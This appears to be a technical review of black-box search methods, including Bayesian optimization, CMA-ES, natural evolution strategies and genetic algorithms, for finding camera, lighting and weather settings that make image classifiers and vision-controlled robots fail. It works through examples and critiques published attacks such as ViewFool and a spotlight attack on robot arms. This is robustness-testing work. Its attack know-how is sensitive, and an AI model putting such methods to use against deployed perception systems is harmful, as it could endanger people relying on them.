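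A step may also require more images for the reinforcement-learning examiner than for Bayesian optimization. The examiner's training formula averages over a batch of 32. If every step renders a full batch, 500 steps require 16,000 images, against about 500 for Bayesian optimization. The paper does not state this explicitly, and its algorithm shows one setting per step. But a full batch per step is much more likely, because collecting 32 single-image steps before each update would have allowed only 15 updates in the whole run. The Adam optimizer moves each weight by roughly the learning rate per update, which is 0.001 here, so 15 updates could hardly have turned a nearly random choice among 100 levels into one that drives AlexNet down to 2%.

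On that reading, the reinforcement-learning examiner had rendered 3,200 images by step 100 and its typical choice was no harder for ResNet34 than at the start, while Bayesian optimization had reached 46% with about 500 images. Yet those 3,200 nearly random images almost certainly included some that the classifier got badly wrong, and the reporting rule leaves those out too. The obvious check is to draw 500 random settings and keep the one with the highest loss. Without that comparison, the table cannot show that either examiner beats random search.

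The averages are noisy. At step 0, both examiners test the same ResNet34 on random settings, yet their results differ by five percentage points. A difference of that size later in the table would mean little, but the drop from 69% to 13% is far too large to be noise.

A second experiment varied the amount of training data and stopped both searches at step 200. With ten training images per object, ResNet34's average probability was 50% under Bayesian optimization and 64% under reinforcement learning. With one image per object, the averages were 11% and 19%. Bayesian optimization did better at all four amounts of training data, even under a reporting rule that put it at a disadvantage.

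### Weather and lighting since 2025

Bayesian optimization over camera and light parameters dates back to at least 2018, when *SADA* used expected improvement as a baseline in searching for views that fool an object detector. Recent studies apply the method to robots, aircraft and cars, and often change the surrogate.

The closest recent match to the stop-sign problem is *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026), which searched for spotlight settings that disrupt robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models. These models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The search varied six parameters: hue, saturation, brightness value, intensity, height and beam angle. The score combined how far the arm strayed from its normal path with whether it failed the task. Each search ran 300 trials, the first 50 random.

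The optimized light reduced the success rate of one model, SmolVLA, to zero on all three groups of simulated tasks. The model had succeeded in 81%, 89% and 58% of attempts under normal light, and in 15%, 8% and 22% under random spotlights. These results are stronger evidence that the model is fragile than that the search outperforms random sampling. The random condition drew a new light for every attempt, so its figures are averages over random lights. A fair comparison would be between the most damaging light from 300 optimized trials and the most damaging of 300 random lights. Given how often random lights caused failure on average, the most damaging one might well have reduced success to nearly zero too.

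Watanabe and colleagues used a tree-structured Parzen estimator instead of a Gaussian process, because they expected a Gaussian process's overhead to become a bottleneck over hundreds of trials. The estimator models where good and bad trials tend to lie and proposes settings that look more like the good ones. The worry about overhead seems exaggerated. Their searches took between 4 and 14 hours, or roughly 50 seconds to 3 minutes per trial, and fitting a Gaussian process to 300 points would probably have added a few seconds at most.

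Weather categories need a different adaptation because they have no built-in distances between them. *AutoODD*, the aircraft-detector test with 1,440 combinations, gets these distances from a language model's text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words with related meanings near each other. It then fits one Gaussian process to each category, such as weather or time of day. A language-model agent proposes most of the tests, but in a fixed share of steps AutoODD instead tests the combination that the Gaussian processes rate most likely to fail. This found failures faster than replacing the agent's choice with a random combination. On a smaller test with 100 combinations of digit and colour, the two methods performed about the same, so the Gaussian processes seem to help only in the larger space. Separate models per category also cannot represent a failure that depends on a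 combination of categories, such as a detector failing only in snow at sunset.

The choice of score can matter as much as the choice of surrogate. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) varied a car's starting position, the side wind and the road's friction, and used Thompson sampling to choose the simulations. It tested driving software rather than an image model, but the search problem has the same form. When the surrogate was trained on a graded score of how far the car moved sideways, one run needed 472 simulations to find all the types of failure. A surrogate trained only on whether each simulation failed explored more widely and found the smaller, hidden group of failures in fewer simulations on average. A graded score is usually better for finding the single worst setting, but it can keep drawing the search back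 to failures already found.

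## CMA-ES and other evolution strategies

An evolution strategy keeps a probability distribution over settings, draws a small population from it, and shifts the distribution towards the settings where the classifier performed worst. Unlike a Gaussian process, which predicts the score at every setting in the cube, it makes no predictions. Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel introduced evolution strategies in the 1960s and 1970s. The best-known modern version is the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES), which *Integer Natural Evolution Strategies* (2026) still ranks as the state of the art among evolution strategies for continuous parameters.

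CMA-ES adds almost no computing time to rendering. *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (Hansen, 2016) gives the algorithm's own computing time as about $3(d+5)^2\times10^{-8}$ seconds per query for $d$ parameters, on a Pentium 4 processor from the early 2000s. For three parameters, such as fog, sun and yaw, that is about two microseconds. This time doesn't increase with the number of earlier queries, whereas fitting a Gaussian process takes longer as scores accumulate.

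### One generation in formulas

The search distribution is a normal distribution with a mean $m$, a step size $\sigma$ and a covariance matrix $C$. The mean is the current best guess at the worst setting, the step size controls how far the search looks around it, and the covariance matrix controls the shape of the cloud of candidates. In each generation CMA-ES draws $q$ settings,

$$s_k = m + \sigma\, y_k,\qquad y_k\sim\mathcal N(0,C),\qquad k=1,\dots,q.$$

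The default population is $q = 4+\lfloor 3\ln d\rfloor$, where the brackets mean rounding down. This gives 6 settings for two parameters, 7 for three and 10 for nine.

After rendering and scoring all $q$ settings, the search sorts them from highest loss to lowest. The top half, $h=\lfloor q/2\rfloor$ settings, survive. Writing $y_{(i)}$ for the step that led to the setting of rank $i$, the mean moves by a weighted average of the surviving steps:

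$$\langle y\rangle=\sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i\,y_{(i)},\qquad m \leftarrow m+\sigma\langle y\rangle,\qquad w_i\propto \ln\frac{q+1}{2}-\ln i.$$

The weights add up to 1, and the best setting gets the most.

The covariance update makes successful steps more likely to recur:

$$C\leftarrow(1-c_1-c_\mu)\,C+c_1\,p\,p^\top+c_\mu\sum_{i=1}^{h}w_i\,y_{(i)}y_{(i)}^\top.$$

The last term stretches the distribution along each surviving step. It cannot tell a step forwards from a step backwards, because $y y^\top$ is the same for $y$ and $-y$. The middle term makes up for that with an evolution path $p$, a fading sum of the mean's recent moves:

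$$p\leftarrow(1-c_c)\,p+\sqrt{c_c(2-c_c)\,\mu_{\text{eff}}}\;\langle y\rangle,\qquad \mu_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Moves in the same direction add up in this sum, and moves in opposite directions cancel. The constants $c_1$, $c_\mu$ and $c_c$ are learning rates whose default values depend on the number of parameters.

A second path, $p_\sigma$, sets the step size. It adds up the same moves with a learning rate $c_\sigma$, after multiplying each one by $C^{-1/2}$ so that its expected length is the same in every direction. The search then compares the path's length with the average length of a standard normal vector, which is what to expect if the ranking were random:

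$$\sigma\leftarrow\sigma\,\exp\!\left[\frac{c_\sigma}{d_\sigma}\left(\frac{\lVert p_\sigma\rVert}{\mathbb E\lVert\mathcal N(0,I)\rVert}-1\right)\right].$$

Here $d_\sigma$ is a damping constant. The step size $\sigma$ grows when the path is long, because successive moves point in similar directions and the search could have covered the same ground in fewer, larger steps. If the moves largely cancel out, usually because the search is circling a peak, the path is short and $\sigma$ shrinks.

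### Six settings by hand

In this example with invented numbers, the sun stays fixed and the search varies only fog and yaw, each rescaled from 0 to 1. The search starts at the midpoint, where the fog density is 0.3 and the camera points straight ahead. The initial step size is $\sigma=0.2$, and the matrix $C$ starts as the identity, so fog and yaw vary independently. The score is again the negative of the margin.

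| Setting | Fog | Yaw | Step $y$ | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 | (1.0, 1.5) | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.1 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.70 | (0.5, 1.0) | −0.6 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.60 | (−0.5, 0.5) | −1.9 | – |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.20 | (0.5, −1.5) | −2.4 | – |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.40 | (−1.5, −0.5) | −3.5 | – |

The weighted step is (1.10, 1.18). It moves the mean to fog 0.72 and yaw 0.74, which correspond to a fog density of 0.43 and a 14° turn to the right. The step-size path has length 1.91, longer than the expected 1.25, so $\sigma$ grows by 18% to 0.235.

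For two parameters the defaults are $c_1=0.155$ and $c_\mu=0.058$. The evolution path starts at zero and becomes (1.46, 1.55), and the update gives

$$C=0.787\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+0.155\begin{pmatrix}2.12&2.26\\2.26&2.41\end{pmatrix}+0.058\begin{pmatrix}1.30&1.21\\1.21&1.58\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.19&0.42\\0.42&1.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

Fog and yaw now have a correlation of 0.34, and the round cloud of candidates has become an ellipse tilted at 47° to the fog axis. The standard deviation is 0.30 along the ellipse's long axis and 0.21 along its short axis, so the next six settings will tend to combine thicker fog with a further turn to the right, or thinner fog with a smaller turn. The version of CMA-ES in Hansen's tutorial also gives negative weights to the rejected half when it updates $C$, which makes similar steps less likely. In this example, the negative weights raise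 the correlation only from 0.34 to 0.35.

The steps in the update all start from the old mean. Measured around the new mean, the three survivors have variances of only 0.08 and 0.20 and a correlation of −0.71. A distribution fitted to them that way would shrink at once and tilt across the direction of progress. Hansen shows that some related algorithms, including a form of the cross-entropy method, measure spread around the new mean, and warns that they can converge too early when populations are small.

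CMA-ES learns the tilt of its sampling cloud slowly. For three parameters, the two covariance learning rates add up to about 0.15, so the covariance reflects roughly the last seven generations, or some 50 queries. A search limited to 50 queries would therefore benefit mostly from moving the mean and resizing the cloud.

### Only the ranking counts

The update depends only on how the scores rank the settings. If setting 1 had scored 400 instead of 0.4, the update would have been identical. Any transformation of the scores that preserves their order also leaves the update unchanged, so with the same random numbers, a search that minimizes the true class's probability and one that maximizes its cross-entropy loss would try exactly the same settings. The choice between probability and margin still matters, because they can rank settings differently.

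CMA-ES uses only the ranking of scores, so it avoids some of the trouble that a Gaussian process has with steep or saturated scores. It doesn't extrapolate, so a sudden jump in the score can't produce wild predictions. Saturation is harmless until it produces ties. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds any probability above about 0.99999997 to 1, and a very confident classifier can reach that level at every setting in a generation, which makes the ranking meaningless. Using the margin on logits as the score avoids this.

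Ranking also discards the size of the differences between scores, so a setting that barely comes first receives the same weight as one that beats the rest by a wide margin. This may be one reason to prefer a Gaussian process when each query takes minutes and the score is smooth.

Noise is harmless if it doesn't change how the settings rank, but it is more likely to change the ranking as the search nears a peak, because a shrinking $\sigma$ produces settings with nearly equal scores. Random variation in the snowflakes could then determine which three settings are kept. Hansen notes that the step-size rule works poorly on very noisy functions and suggests a larger population or slower learning of the covariance.

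### Plateaus, separate failures and edges

When the score records only whether the label flipped, every setting in the first generation may tie, and the search then ranks them arbitrarily. Under random ranking, the mean has no preferred direction and the logarithm of $\sigma$ has no tendency to rise or fall, so the samples wander around the starting point. That is probably worse than drawing at random from the whole cube, which covers more of it. Hansen treats a flat score as a reason to stop and define a better one. His rule stops the search once the best score has not changed for $10+\lceil 30d/q\rceil$ generations, which for fog, sun and yaw means 23 generations, or 161 queries.

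Separate failure regions cause a different problem, because a normal distribution has only one centre. If the stop sign fails both in thick fog and under a low sun, and the survivors of one generation come from both regions, their average is a moderately foggy scene with the sun at a medium height, which may be harmless. Over further generations, the distribution usually settles on one region and misses the other. Step-size control protects against the distribution shrinking too early, but not against the search ending at a local peak. The usual remedy is restarting from a new random point, often with a larger population each time, since larger populations search more globally. Hansen estimates that convergence slows at most in proportion to the population size.

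CMA-ES draws settings from a normal distribution, which has no limits, so some can fall outside the cube. The worst weather often lies at the edge of the cube, where the fog is as thick as the tester permits. In the worked example, about a quarter of the next generation would fall outside the square. Redrawing those settings until they fit is simple and works well when the peak lies inside. Moving each one to the nearest permitted value before the update is also simple, but Hansen advises against it because the update assumes normally distributed steps, and the step size can then diverge or shrink too fast. A third option is to render the nearest permitted setting, keep the original point in the update, and subtract from its score a penalty that grows with the distance between the two. This seems the safest of the three when the worst case is likely to be maximum fog.

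### CMA-Search

Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, applied CMA-ES to camera and lighting parameters to test whether a classifier fails on settings within the range it was trained on. They rendered about half a million images of ShapeNet objects, using 40 objects in each of 11 categories and 1,000 random settings per object. They removed the objects' textures and kept the background constant, so only the object's shape, the camera and the lights varied.

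The camera has ten parameters: one for its field of view and three each for its position, the point it looks at and its upward direction. Each lamp adds eleven more, for size, position, aim and colour, and a scene has one to four lamps. Although the renderer was differentiable, gradient descent struggled to find failures within the training range, which the researchers attributed to the small number of parameters.

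Their method, CMA-Search, starts at the setting of a correctly classified image and lowers the probability the classifier assigns to the true class. It stops at the first misclassification, or after 15 iterations. The researchers ran it from 20 correctly classified images per classifier and averaged the results of ten such tests. The table also gives each classifier's accuracy on fresh images from the same distribution. The change is the distance between the original and failing settings, as a percentage of the parameters' range.

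| Classifier | Accuracy on fresh images | Camera: success | Camera: mean change | Lighting: success | Lighting: mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 1.83% | 42% | 6.52% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 1.79% | 36% | 5.36% |
| Anti-Aliased Networks | 82% | 45% | 2.32% | 40% | 7.03% |
| Truly Shift Invariant | 80% | 53% | 2.22% | 25% | 6.72% |
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 1.34% | 65% | 4.63% |
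| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 1.27% | 51% | 4.54% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 1.22% | 55% | 4.49% |

The first four classifiers are convolutional networks, and the last three are transformers. Two of the convolutional networks are designed to keep predictions steady when an object shifts within the picture. They did somewhat better on camera changes but still did poorly. Each figure is based on 200 starting images, so differences of a few points mean little.

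These results show that failures lie close to many correctly classified images, but they are much weaker evidence that CMA-ES was needed to find those failures. ResNet18 got a quarter of fresh random images wrong, so failures were common throughout its training range, and Madan and colleagues saw no clear pattern in where they lay. Across the seven classifiers, the success rate of the camera search is closely and inversely related to ordinary accuracy. The four most accurate classifiers have the four lowest success rates, in almost exactly the reverse order, and the three transformers have the lowest accuracy and the highest success rates. The success rate could therefore reflect little more than how common errors are.

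Like the test of the Adversarial Examiner, the study appears to include no random search with the same number of queries. Here, such a search would draw settings close to the same starting image. The study also does not report the population size, but the default for ten parameters is 10, which would allow up to 150 queries. If about 0.8% of the settings near every image caused an error, 150 independent draws would succeed 71% of the time without any learning. A local error rate of 0.8% is plausible for a classifier with an overall error rate of 25%.

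The covariance may also have contributed little. At the default rates for ten parameters, and leaving out the negative weights, more than half of $C$ would still be the starting identity matrix after 15 generations. The first generation is only random sampling around the starting image, so counting the searches that succeeded there would show how much the later generations added.

A change smaller than the reported 1.83% may also cause a failure, because CMA-Search stops at the first failure it finds instead of minimizing the distance. The reported figure therefore depends on how widely the first generation was spread. Still, finding a failure this close to a correctly classified image is a stronger result than finding one anywhere in the range, so a fair comparison would fix the distance as well as the number of queries.

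The team also tested the method on photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, using a neural network to generate slightly shifted views. The method found failures of ResNet18 and of CLIP, a model that matches images to text. The researchers excluded the blurry images that the network sometimes produced, and they caution that the remaining views may not belong to the training distribution.

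### Adding the failures to the training set

Madan and colleagues tried training networks on the failures that CMA-Search found, using an artificial task with 100 input numbers per example. Every number lay between −10 and 10 for one class and between 20 and 40 for the other. A simple decision tree could separate the two classes, and the trained networks passed 99% accuracy on new points. But CMA-Search, allowed up to 1,500 iterations, found a failure near every correctly classified point it started from. The researchers added 20,000 of these failures to the 100,000 training points and retrained, but the search's success rate stayed at 100%.

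They argue that the failures came from inside the training distribution, so adding them only made the dataset slightly larger. That is plausible, but the experiment is also a weak form of adversarial training, because they searched for training failures only once, against the old weights.

The number of inputs also matters. Networks did become robust with enough data, but going from 20 to 100 inputs raised the amount needed almost a hundredfold, and with 500 inputs even 10 million points were not enough. Fog, sun and yaw involve only a few inputs, so the failed retraining is weak evidence about whether similar data would help with the stop sign.

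Another result from the same task suggests that measuring robustness on a single network can be misleading. The search succeeded 14% of the time on one robust network, trained on 100,000 points with 20 inputs each. When the researchers trained other networks on the same data from different random starting weights, the success rate rose to 99%. It stayed low with new data or a new training run from the original starting weights.

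### Natural evolution strategies

CMA-ES came out of decades of practical experiment, and Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Evolution Strategies*, wanted a method that follows from a single principle. They choose a distribution $\pi(s\mid\theta)$ over settings, with adjustable parameters $\theta$ such as its mean and spread, and climb the gradient of the average score under it:

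$$J(\theta)=\mathbb E_{s\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\theta)}\big[L(s)\big].$$

The average can have a gradient even when the renderer has none. Shifting a normal distribution slightly changes the probability of each setting smoothly, whatever the score does at that setting. In symbols,

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E\big[L(s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(s\mid\theta)\big]\approx\frac1q\sum_{k=1}^{q}L(s_k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(s_k\mid\theta).$$

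The right-hand side needs only the scores of $q$ sampled settings and the derivative of the distribution, which has a known formula, so the search is still derivative-free with respect to the image and the classifier.

Following this gradient directly works badly because the steps get larger as the search approaches a peak, where they should get smaller. With one parameter, mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a sample is $s=\mu+\sigma\varepsilon$, and it contributes $L\,\varepsilon/\sigma$ to the gradient for $\mu$. As $\sigma$ falls from 0.1 to 0.01 near the peak, the same $L$ and $\varepsilon$ produce a step ten times larger. Wierstra and colleagues show such a search overshooting the peak and starting again, and find that smaller learning rates or larger populations only delay the problem.

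The natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the distribution, instead of by how much it changes the numbers $\mu$ and $\sigma$. In practice this means multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which for a normal distribution turns the two contributions into

$$\Delta\mu\propto L\,\sigma\varepsilon,\qquad \Delta\sigma\propto L\,\sigma\,\frac{\varepsilon^2-1}{2}.$$

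Steps now shrink along with $\sigma$. A high-loss sample more than one standard deviation from the mean widens the distribution, and one closer to the mean narrows it.

The resulting method is closely related to CMA-ES, whose updates can also be derived from natural gradients. In practice, the formulas above differ from CMA-ES in using the raw loss, so rescaling the loss changes the search. Wierstra and colleagues remove this dependence by replacing losses with rank-based values. Averaging also helps with pass/fail scores, because $J$ becomes the probability of failure under the distribution, which varies smoothly with the distribution's parameters. The estimate is still uninformative if no sampled setting fails.

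### ViewFool

*ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) uses a natural evolution strategy to find camera positions that mislead a classifier. To test real objects as well as synthetic ones, it represents each object with a neural radiance field, a small network that learns from photographs how the object looks from any direction. The synthetic tests use 100 objects, each with its own network trained on 100 images.

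A radiance field is differentiable, so an ordinary gradient method could work in principle, but computing the gradient for a single image of 400 by 400 pixels took more than 300 gigabytes of GPU memory. The evolution strategy only has to run the renderer forwards, and can do so a piece at a time.

The search covers six camera parameters, three for rotation and three for position. ViewFool draws six normal variables $u$ and passes each through a function that levels off at the permitted limits,

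$$v=a\tanh(u)+b,$$

where $b$ is the middle of the range and $a$ is half its width. No sample can fall outside, which removes the need for redrawing or penalties. A setting exactly at the limit would require an infinite $u$, but the search can get as close as it likes.

Maximizing average loss alone would shrink the distribution to a single point, because the average can never exceed the maximum. ViewFool therefore adds a small bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is. A region of bad viewpoints is more useful than a single one because nobody can place a real camera at exactly the computed position. A region also guards against failures that come from flaws in the radiance field. Each search used 50 samples in each of 100 iterations, or 5,000 queries per object, and took about 4.5 hours on one graphics card, a little over three seconds per query.

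The table shows how often the views fooled two classifiers when rotation and position could both vary. The "central view" is the single viewpoint the search returns, rendered first from the radiance field and then from the original 3D model.

| Classifier | Method | Views from the distribution | Central view, radiance field | Central view, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Random search | 54% | – | – |
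| ResNet-50 | ViewFool, no entropy bonus | 92% | 96% | 87% |
| ResNet-50 | ViewFool, with bonus | 89% | 98% | 91% |
| ViT-B/16 | Random search | 48% | – | – |
| ViT-B/16 | ViewFool, no entropy bonus | 85% | 91% | 77% |
| ViT-B/16 | ViewFool, with bonus | 82% | 92% | 88% |

The entropy bonus lowers the values in the first column slightly and raises those in the last, most clearly for ViT-B/16. This supports the argument that spreading the search makes the failures it finds less dependent on flaws in the radiance field.

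The comparison with random search is as uneven as in the spotlight study by Watanabe and colleagues. The 54% seems to be an average over random views, while ViewFool used 5,000 queries on each object. If every object failed on 54% of random views, five random views would include at least one failure 98% of the time, which matches ViewFool's best figure. Some objects are surely harder than that, but 5,000 random views should include a failure for most of them. Unlike random search, ViewFool directly provides a region in which about nine views in ten fail.

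The failures can carry over to physical objects. In one example, ResNet-50 correctly classified a photograph of a street sign with 99.55% confidence, but from an adversarial viewpoint it classified the same sign as a cinema with 58.45% confidence. Dong and colleagues also built ImageNet-V, a test set of adversarial views on which 40 classifiers of various kinds lost considerable accuracy.

Like CMA-ES, ViewFool uses a single normal distribution and has trouble with separate failure regions. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) criticizes it for not finding diverse viewpoints. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single distribution with a mixture of several, which can cover views from above and behind at the same time, and builds the new search into a training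 method.

### Searching for settings that work

CMA-ES can also search for conditions under which a classifier succeeds. For *MAPS*, Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,618 detailed 3D objects from 560 ImageNet classes, to be rendered in Blender under nine parameters for camera, light and background. Before blaming a classifier for failing on an object, they checked whether it could recognize the object at all, using CMA-ES to look for any setting at which its top answer was correct. The search maximized the log-probability of the true class.

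Each search started at a random point of the unit cube with a step size of 0.2 and ran for up to 100 generations. If it failed, it restarted from another random point, for up to ten runs in total. The paper gives the population size as 6, but the default CMA-ES formula it quotes gives 10 for nine parameters. The maximum budget was therefore either 6,000 or 10,000 queries per object.

Most objects needed far less. For ViT-B/16, the median was 7 generations, or 42 to 70 queries, and 82.5% of the objects needed only one run. ViT-B/16 recognized 2,605 of the 2,618 objects, ResNet-50 recognized 2,604, and the much older AlexNet recognized 2,581. Without restarts, ViT-B/16 would have appeared to fail on more than 400 objects.

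All three classifiers failed to recognize five objects. Most of these were long and thin, such as a bullet train and a chain, and filled very few pixels even at the closest permitted camera distance. When the researchers let the camera come closer, ViT-B/16 recognized all five. The limits of the search space had caused the failures, so more restarts or a better optimizer could not have fixed them.

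Random sampling might have done as well as CMA-ES on the easy objects. Galella and colleagues do not compare the two directly, but another of their experiments offers a partial comparison. For objects from 100 of the classes, they rendered 5,000 settings each with Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the points evenly over the range of every parameter, and showed the images to 20 classifiers. In 99 classes, at least one classifier was right at least once. The exception was the scarf, which no classifier recognized in any image. Every object in the experiment had already passed the CMA-ES check, so the guided search had found a recognizable view of a scarf that the 5,000 evenly spread views missed. One class is weak evidence, but it fits the expectation that guidance helps when the target region is very small and the score gives some indication of where it is.

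In the 5,000-image samples, camera distance and elevation were among the three strongest influences on the margin for all 20 classifiers, and the lighting parameters mattered less. CMA-Search likewise succeeded more often, and with smaller changes, when it searched camera parameters than when it searched lighting parameters. A tester with a small budget could reasonably search the camera parameters first.

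CMA-ES also suits attacks on robot-control models, such as the six-parameter spotlight attack. Its default population for six parameters is nine, so the attack's 300 trials would allow about 33 generations. The trials in a generation are independent, so nine simulators could run them at once and cut the search time to roughly a ninth.

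## Genetic algorithms for combinations of perturbations

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of complete settings and makes new ones by recombining parts of old ones and changing some values at random. CMA-ES and Gaussian processes normally take a fixed-length list of numbers. A tester may instead want to know which effects to apply to a picture, in what order and how strongly, for example fog of density 0.4, then motion blur, then a rotation of 8°. Such a setting mixes categories with numbers, and its length can vary. The order also matters, because blur smears snowflakes only if it is applied after the snow.

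In *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) survey attacks and defences of this kind and find evolutionary search particularly suitable when candidates are discrete or structured. A genetic algorithm only needs a way to mix two settings and a way to alter one, neither of which requires a gradient or a distance between settings.

### One generation

The search first encodes each setting as a list of genes. A gene can hold a number, such as the fog density, or a category, such as rain, snow or dust. Mutation can replace rain with dust directly, so the categories don't need an order. The fitness of a setting is its score, which is again the negative of the margin.

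Parent selection favours settings with high fitness. In a tournament, the algorithm draws a few settings at random and picks the best as a parent. With a population of four and tournaments between two different settings, the best setting wins 1/2 of the tournaments on average, the second-best 1/3, the third-best 1/6 and the worst none. Tournament selection, like CMA-ES, uses only the ranking of the scores.

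Crossover then joins part of one parent to part of another, and mutation changes a gene at random. A validity check discards any child outside the permitted set $S$ before it uses a query. Survivor selection decides which parents and children form the next population.

*Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Gao, Saha and colleagues, 2020) sets limits for SENSEI, a tool that runs a genetic algorithm during training. Rotation stays within 30° either way, translation within 10% of the image size (3 pixels for an image 32 pixels wide) and shear, which slants the image, within 0.1. The following example uses these limits with invented settings and scores.

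| Setting | Origin | Rotation | Translation | Shear | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | current population | 12° | 2 px | −0.08 | −0.4 |
| B | current population | −20° | −3 px | 0.05 | −0.9 |
| C | current population | 5° | 0 px | 0.02 | −2.6 |
| D | current population | −3° | 1 px | −0.01 | −3.1 |
| E | crossover of A and B | 12° | −3 px | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| F | mutation of A | 27° | 2 px | −0.08 | −0.7 |

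Crossover cuts A and B after the first gene, so E gets its rotation from A and its translation and shear from B. Mutation produces F by replacing A's rotation with a new random value, 27°. Both children pass the validity check, but a rotation of 35° would have failed. The generation needs two queries, because the scores of A to D are already known. The best four of the six settings, E, A, F and B, survive.

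Crossover alone could not have produced F. The four original settings have four values for each gene, which allow 64 combinations, none of which includes a rotation of 27°.

The program must rotate the original image by 27° to produce F's picture. If it started from A's picture, which is already rotated by 12°, the total would be 39°, which is outside the limits even though F's genes are within them. Such changes would add up over several generations. Each rotation would also blur the pixels slightly and bring in more black from beyond the edges of the photograph, so the picture would deteriorate even if the angles cancelled out. Gao and colleagues therefore always transform the original image.

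Because parents compete with their children, the best score never falls from one generation to the next. When scores are noisy, though, a setting with one lucky score can stay in the population for a long time. Scoring the survivors again would solve this but would require more queries. The population can also become nearly identical, so that crossover produces almost nothing new. *When Surfaces Lie* (2026), which searches for simulated wrinkles that mislead image models, keeps the best settings of each generation and adds some new random ones.

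### Lists of varying length

One way to encode a choice of effects is to give each effect a switch and a strength. Five effects then need a fixed-length list of ten genes. However, a strength has no influence while its switch is off, so many mutations change nothing. This encoding also can't represent the order of the effects or repeat an effect.

The alternative is to store the effects themselves in the order they are applied. Crossover can then cut the two parents at different places. Suppose one parent is rotation, saturation, hue, and the other is contrast, rotation, brightness, rotation. If crossover cuts the first after two effects and the second after one, the child is rotation, saturation, rotation, brightness, rotation.

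That child rotates the picture three times. If the total rotation must stay within 10°, each step may use only 3.3°, while the parents allowed 10° and 5° per step. A strength copied from a parent may therefore be too large, in which case the child fails the validity check unless the strength is reduced. The check can also reject meaningless combinations, as Sorokin and Friedl's constraints did.

### When crossover helps

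The usual argument for crossover is the building-block hypothesis, which *Potholes on the Royal Road* describes as repeatedly combining compact partial solutions from different individuals into more complete ones. Crossover works best when each part's value depends little on the rest of the setting. The following table gives invented scores for a case where fog and a low sun each do some harm and a case where they do harm only together.

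| Fog | Sun | Score if the harms add up | Score if only the combination does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin | High | −4 | −4 |
| Thick | High | −2 | −4 |
| Thin | Low | −1 | −4 |
| Thick | Low | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the harms add up and the parents are thick fog with a high sun and thin fog with a low sun. Exchanging the sun positions gives one child with both harms, thick fog and a low sun, and one with neither. The average score stays at −1.5, but the first child scores 1, better than either parent, and survivor selection keeps it. *Self-Adaptation in Evolving Systems* shows that crossover between two such genes does not change average fitness over a single step when their contributions add, so the benefit comes from the selection that follows.

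If thick fog and a low sun do harm only in combination, crossing them with thin fog and a high sun produces two harmless children, and the average score falls from −1.5 to −4. This wastes two queries, but the harmful parent can survive, so the search does not have to find the combination again. Crossover could also create the harmful combination from the two middle rows of the table, but those settings score no better than clear weather, so selection does not favor them. CMA-ES can learn a correlation between thick fog and a low sun and sample the two together, whereas a standard genetic algorithm keeps them together only in the settings that survive.

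When crossover uses one random cut, it separates genes more often the farther apart they are. With nine genes, the cut separates two neighbouring genes one time in eight and always separates the first from the last. Parameters that probably interact should therefore sit next to each other. Uniform crossover picks the parent of each gene by a coin flip, so it separates any two genes half the time.

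Crossover may not be the best choice even when the score is a sum of separate contributions. *Let's Get Ready to Rumble* (Sastry and Goldberg, 2004) analysed scores that are sums over separate groups of genes, assuming that both operators knew the groups. Mutation within the groups was more efficient than crossover when the scores were exact, but less efficient when they contained random noise. If fog, sun and yaw contributed separately to an exact score, a tester could try 20 levels of each in turn with about 60 queries, instead of the 8,000 needed to try every combination.

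### Evolving a list of image changes

Sun, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective Evolutionary Search of Variable-length Composite Semantic Perturbations*, evolved lists drawn from five image changes (hue, saturation, rotation, brightness and contrast). They coded the changes as the integers 0 to 4 and let each list have up to eight entries, with repeats. When a change occurs twice, each occurrence gets half of its permitted range. The genetic algorithm selects only the changes and their order. A gradient method then sets their strengths for each image, so the complete attack requires access to the classifier's weights.

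The search has two objectives, low robust accuracy and a small pixel difference between the changed and original images. One list dominates another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. The lists that no other list dominates form the Pareto front. Sun and colleagues used NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that prefers lists on or near the front and, among equally ranked lists, those with few close neighbours. The lists it keeps therefore cover a range of trade-offs. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) applies the same principle to robot navigation. Its two objectives are the change in the network's control output and the number of altered pixels.

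A second objective isn't needed to find the worst setting within fixed limits, and it diverts some queries to mild settings. A second objective is more useful when the tester is unsure where to set the limits, because the Pareto front shows how much damage each amount of change can do. Pixel difference is a crude measure of change, since even a small rotation changes many pixels without making the picture look unnatural.

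The population contained 20 lists and evolved for 20 generations. After each generation, a neighbourhood search took one list from the front and tried replacing each effect with each of the other four. One pass over a list of seven effects tests 28 neighbours, more than the 20 children in a generation, so the neighbourhood search probably accounted for much of the search effort. Scoring a list meant attacking 500 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, or 100 from ImageNet.

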